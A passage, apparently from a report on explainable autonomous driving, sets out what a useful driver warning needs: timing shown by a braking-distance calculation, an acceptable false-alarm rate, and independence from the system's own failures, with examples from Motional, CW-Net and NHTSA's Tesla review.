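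The quizzes tested what people understood and remembered about scenes they had already watched, so the study provides no direct evidence about prediction. It does suggest that the system should give passengers a short, accurate explanation automatically and let them ask questions if they want more.

### What a warning needs

A warning asks more of the driver than an explanation does, because it is useful only if she can act on it. It therefore has to come early enough. Suppose that a car is travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, and that the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². The distance she needs to stop is

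27.8 × 1.5 + 27.8² / (2 × 7) ≈ 97 metres,

which the car covers in 3.5 seconds. A warning 1.5 seconds before impact, about what the monitor by Liang and colleagues would give, would reach her just in time to touch the brake. A driver who has to look up from a phone and work out what is wrong needs longer still. Many explanations come too late by this standard. The reading for a stopped vehicle on Motional's track rose only shortly before the car braked, which is early enough to understand the stop but not to warn the driver behind.

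The warning must also be right often enough that drivers keep responding to it. This is hard because failures are so rare that even a good predictor produces mostly false alarms. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), between 12% and 41% of a classifier's alarms were correct, even though it received exact distances and speeds from a simulator and the tests were designed to provoke failures. How often a warning must be right depends on what the driver must do in response. Drivers may tolerate frequent false alarms from a light that means "watch the road", but not from one that means "brake now".

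The third requirement is the hardest to meet because a warning must work even when the system does not register its own mistake. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) includes the safety goal that the vehicle detect malfunctions and departures from its design domain and tell the driver about them. This goal is reasonable, but a car can't report a failure it hasn't detected, which was the problem in some of the Tesla crashes NHTSA reviewed.

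A second sensor or a separate program can help if it makes different mistakes from the main system. If the main system misses one obstacle in 1,000 and an independent check misses one in 100, both will miss the same obstacle only once in 100,000. If the check uses the main system's list of detected objects, it will miss every obstacle left off that list, and the combined rate stays at one in 1,000. CW-Net has this limitation because its concepts come from the planner's own numbers. It exposed the problem with the cyclist only because the driver could compare the screen with the road. The driver acted as the independent check, which works only while the driver is watching both.

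A warning about a known weakness can meet all three requirements without new technology. Once Motional's engineers had found that the planner received no information about cyclists, they could have told every safety driver before the next trip. That warning would have come in time, applied to every cyclist and not depended on the car noticing anything. Drivers would still have had to act on it when a cyclist appeared, and some of the trained drivers near Gothenburg failed to act on a similar warning. Such warnings also cover only weaknesses already found, and they become misleading if an update fixes the fault and nobody tells the drivers.
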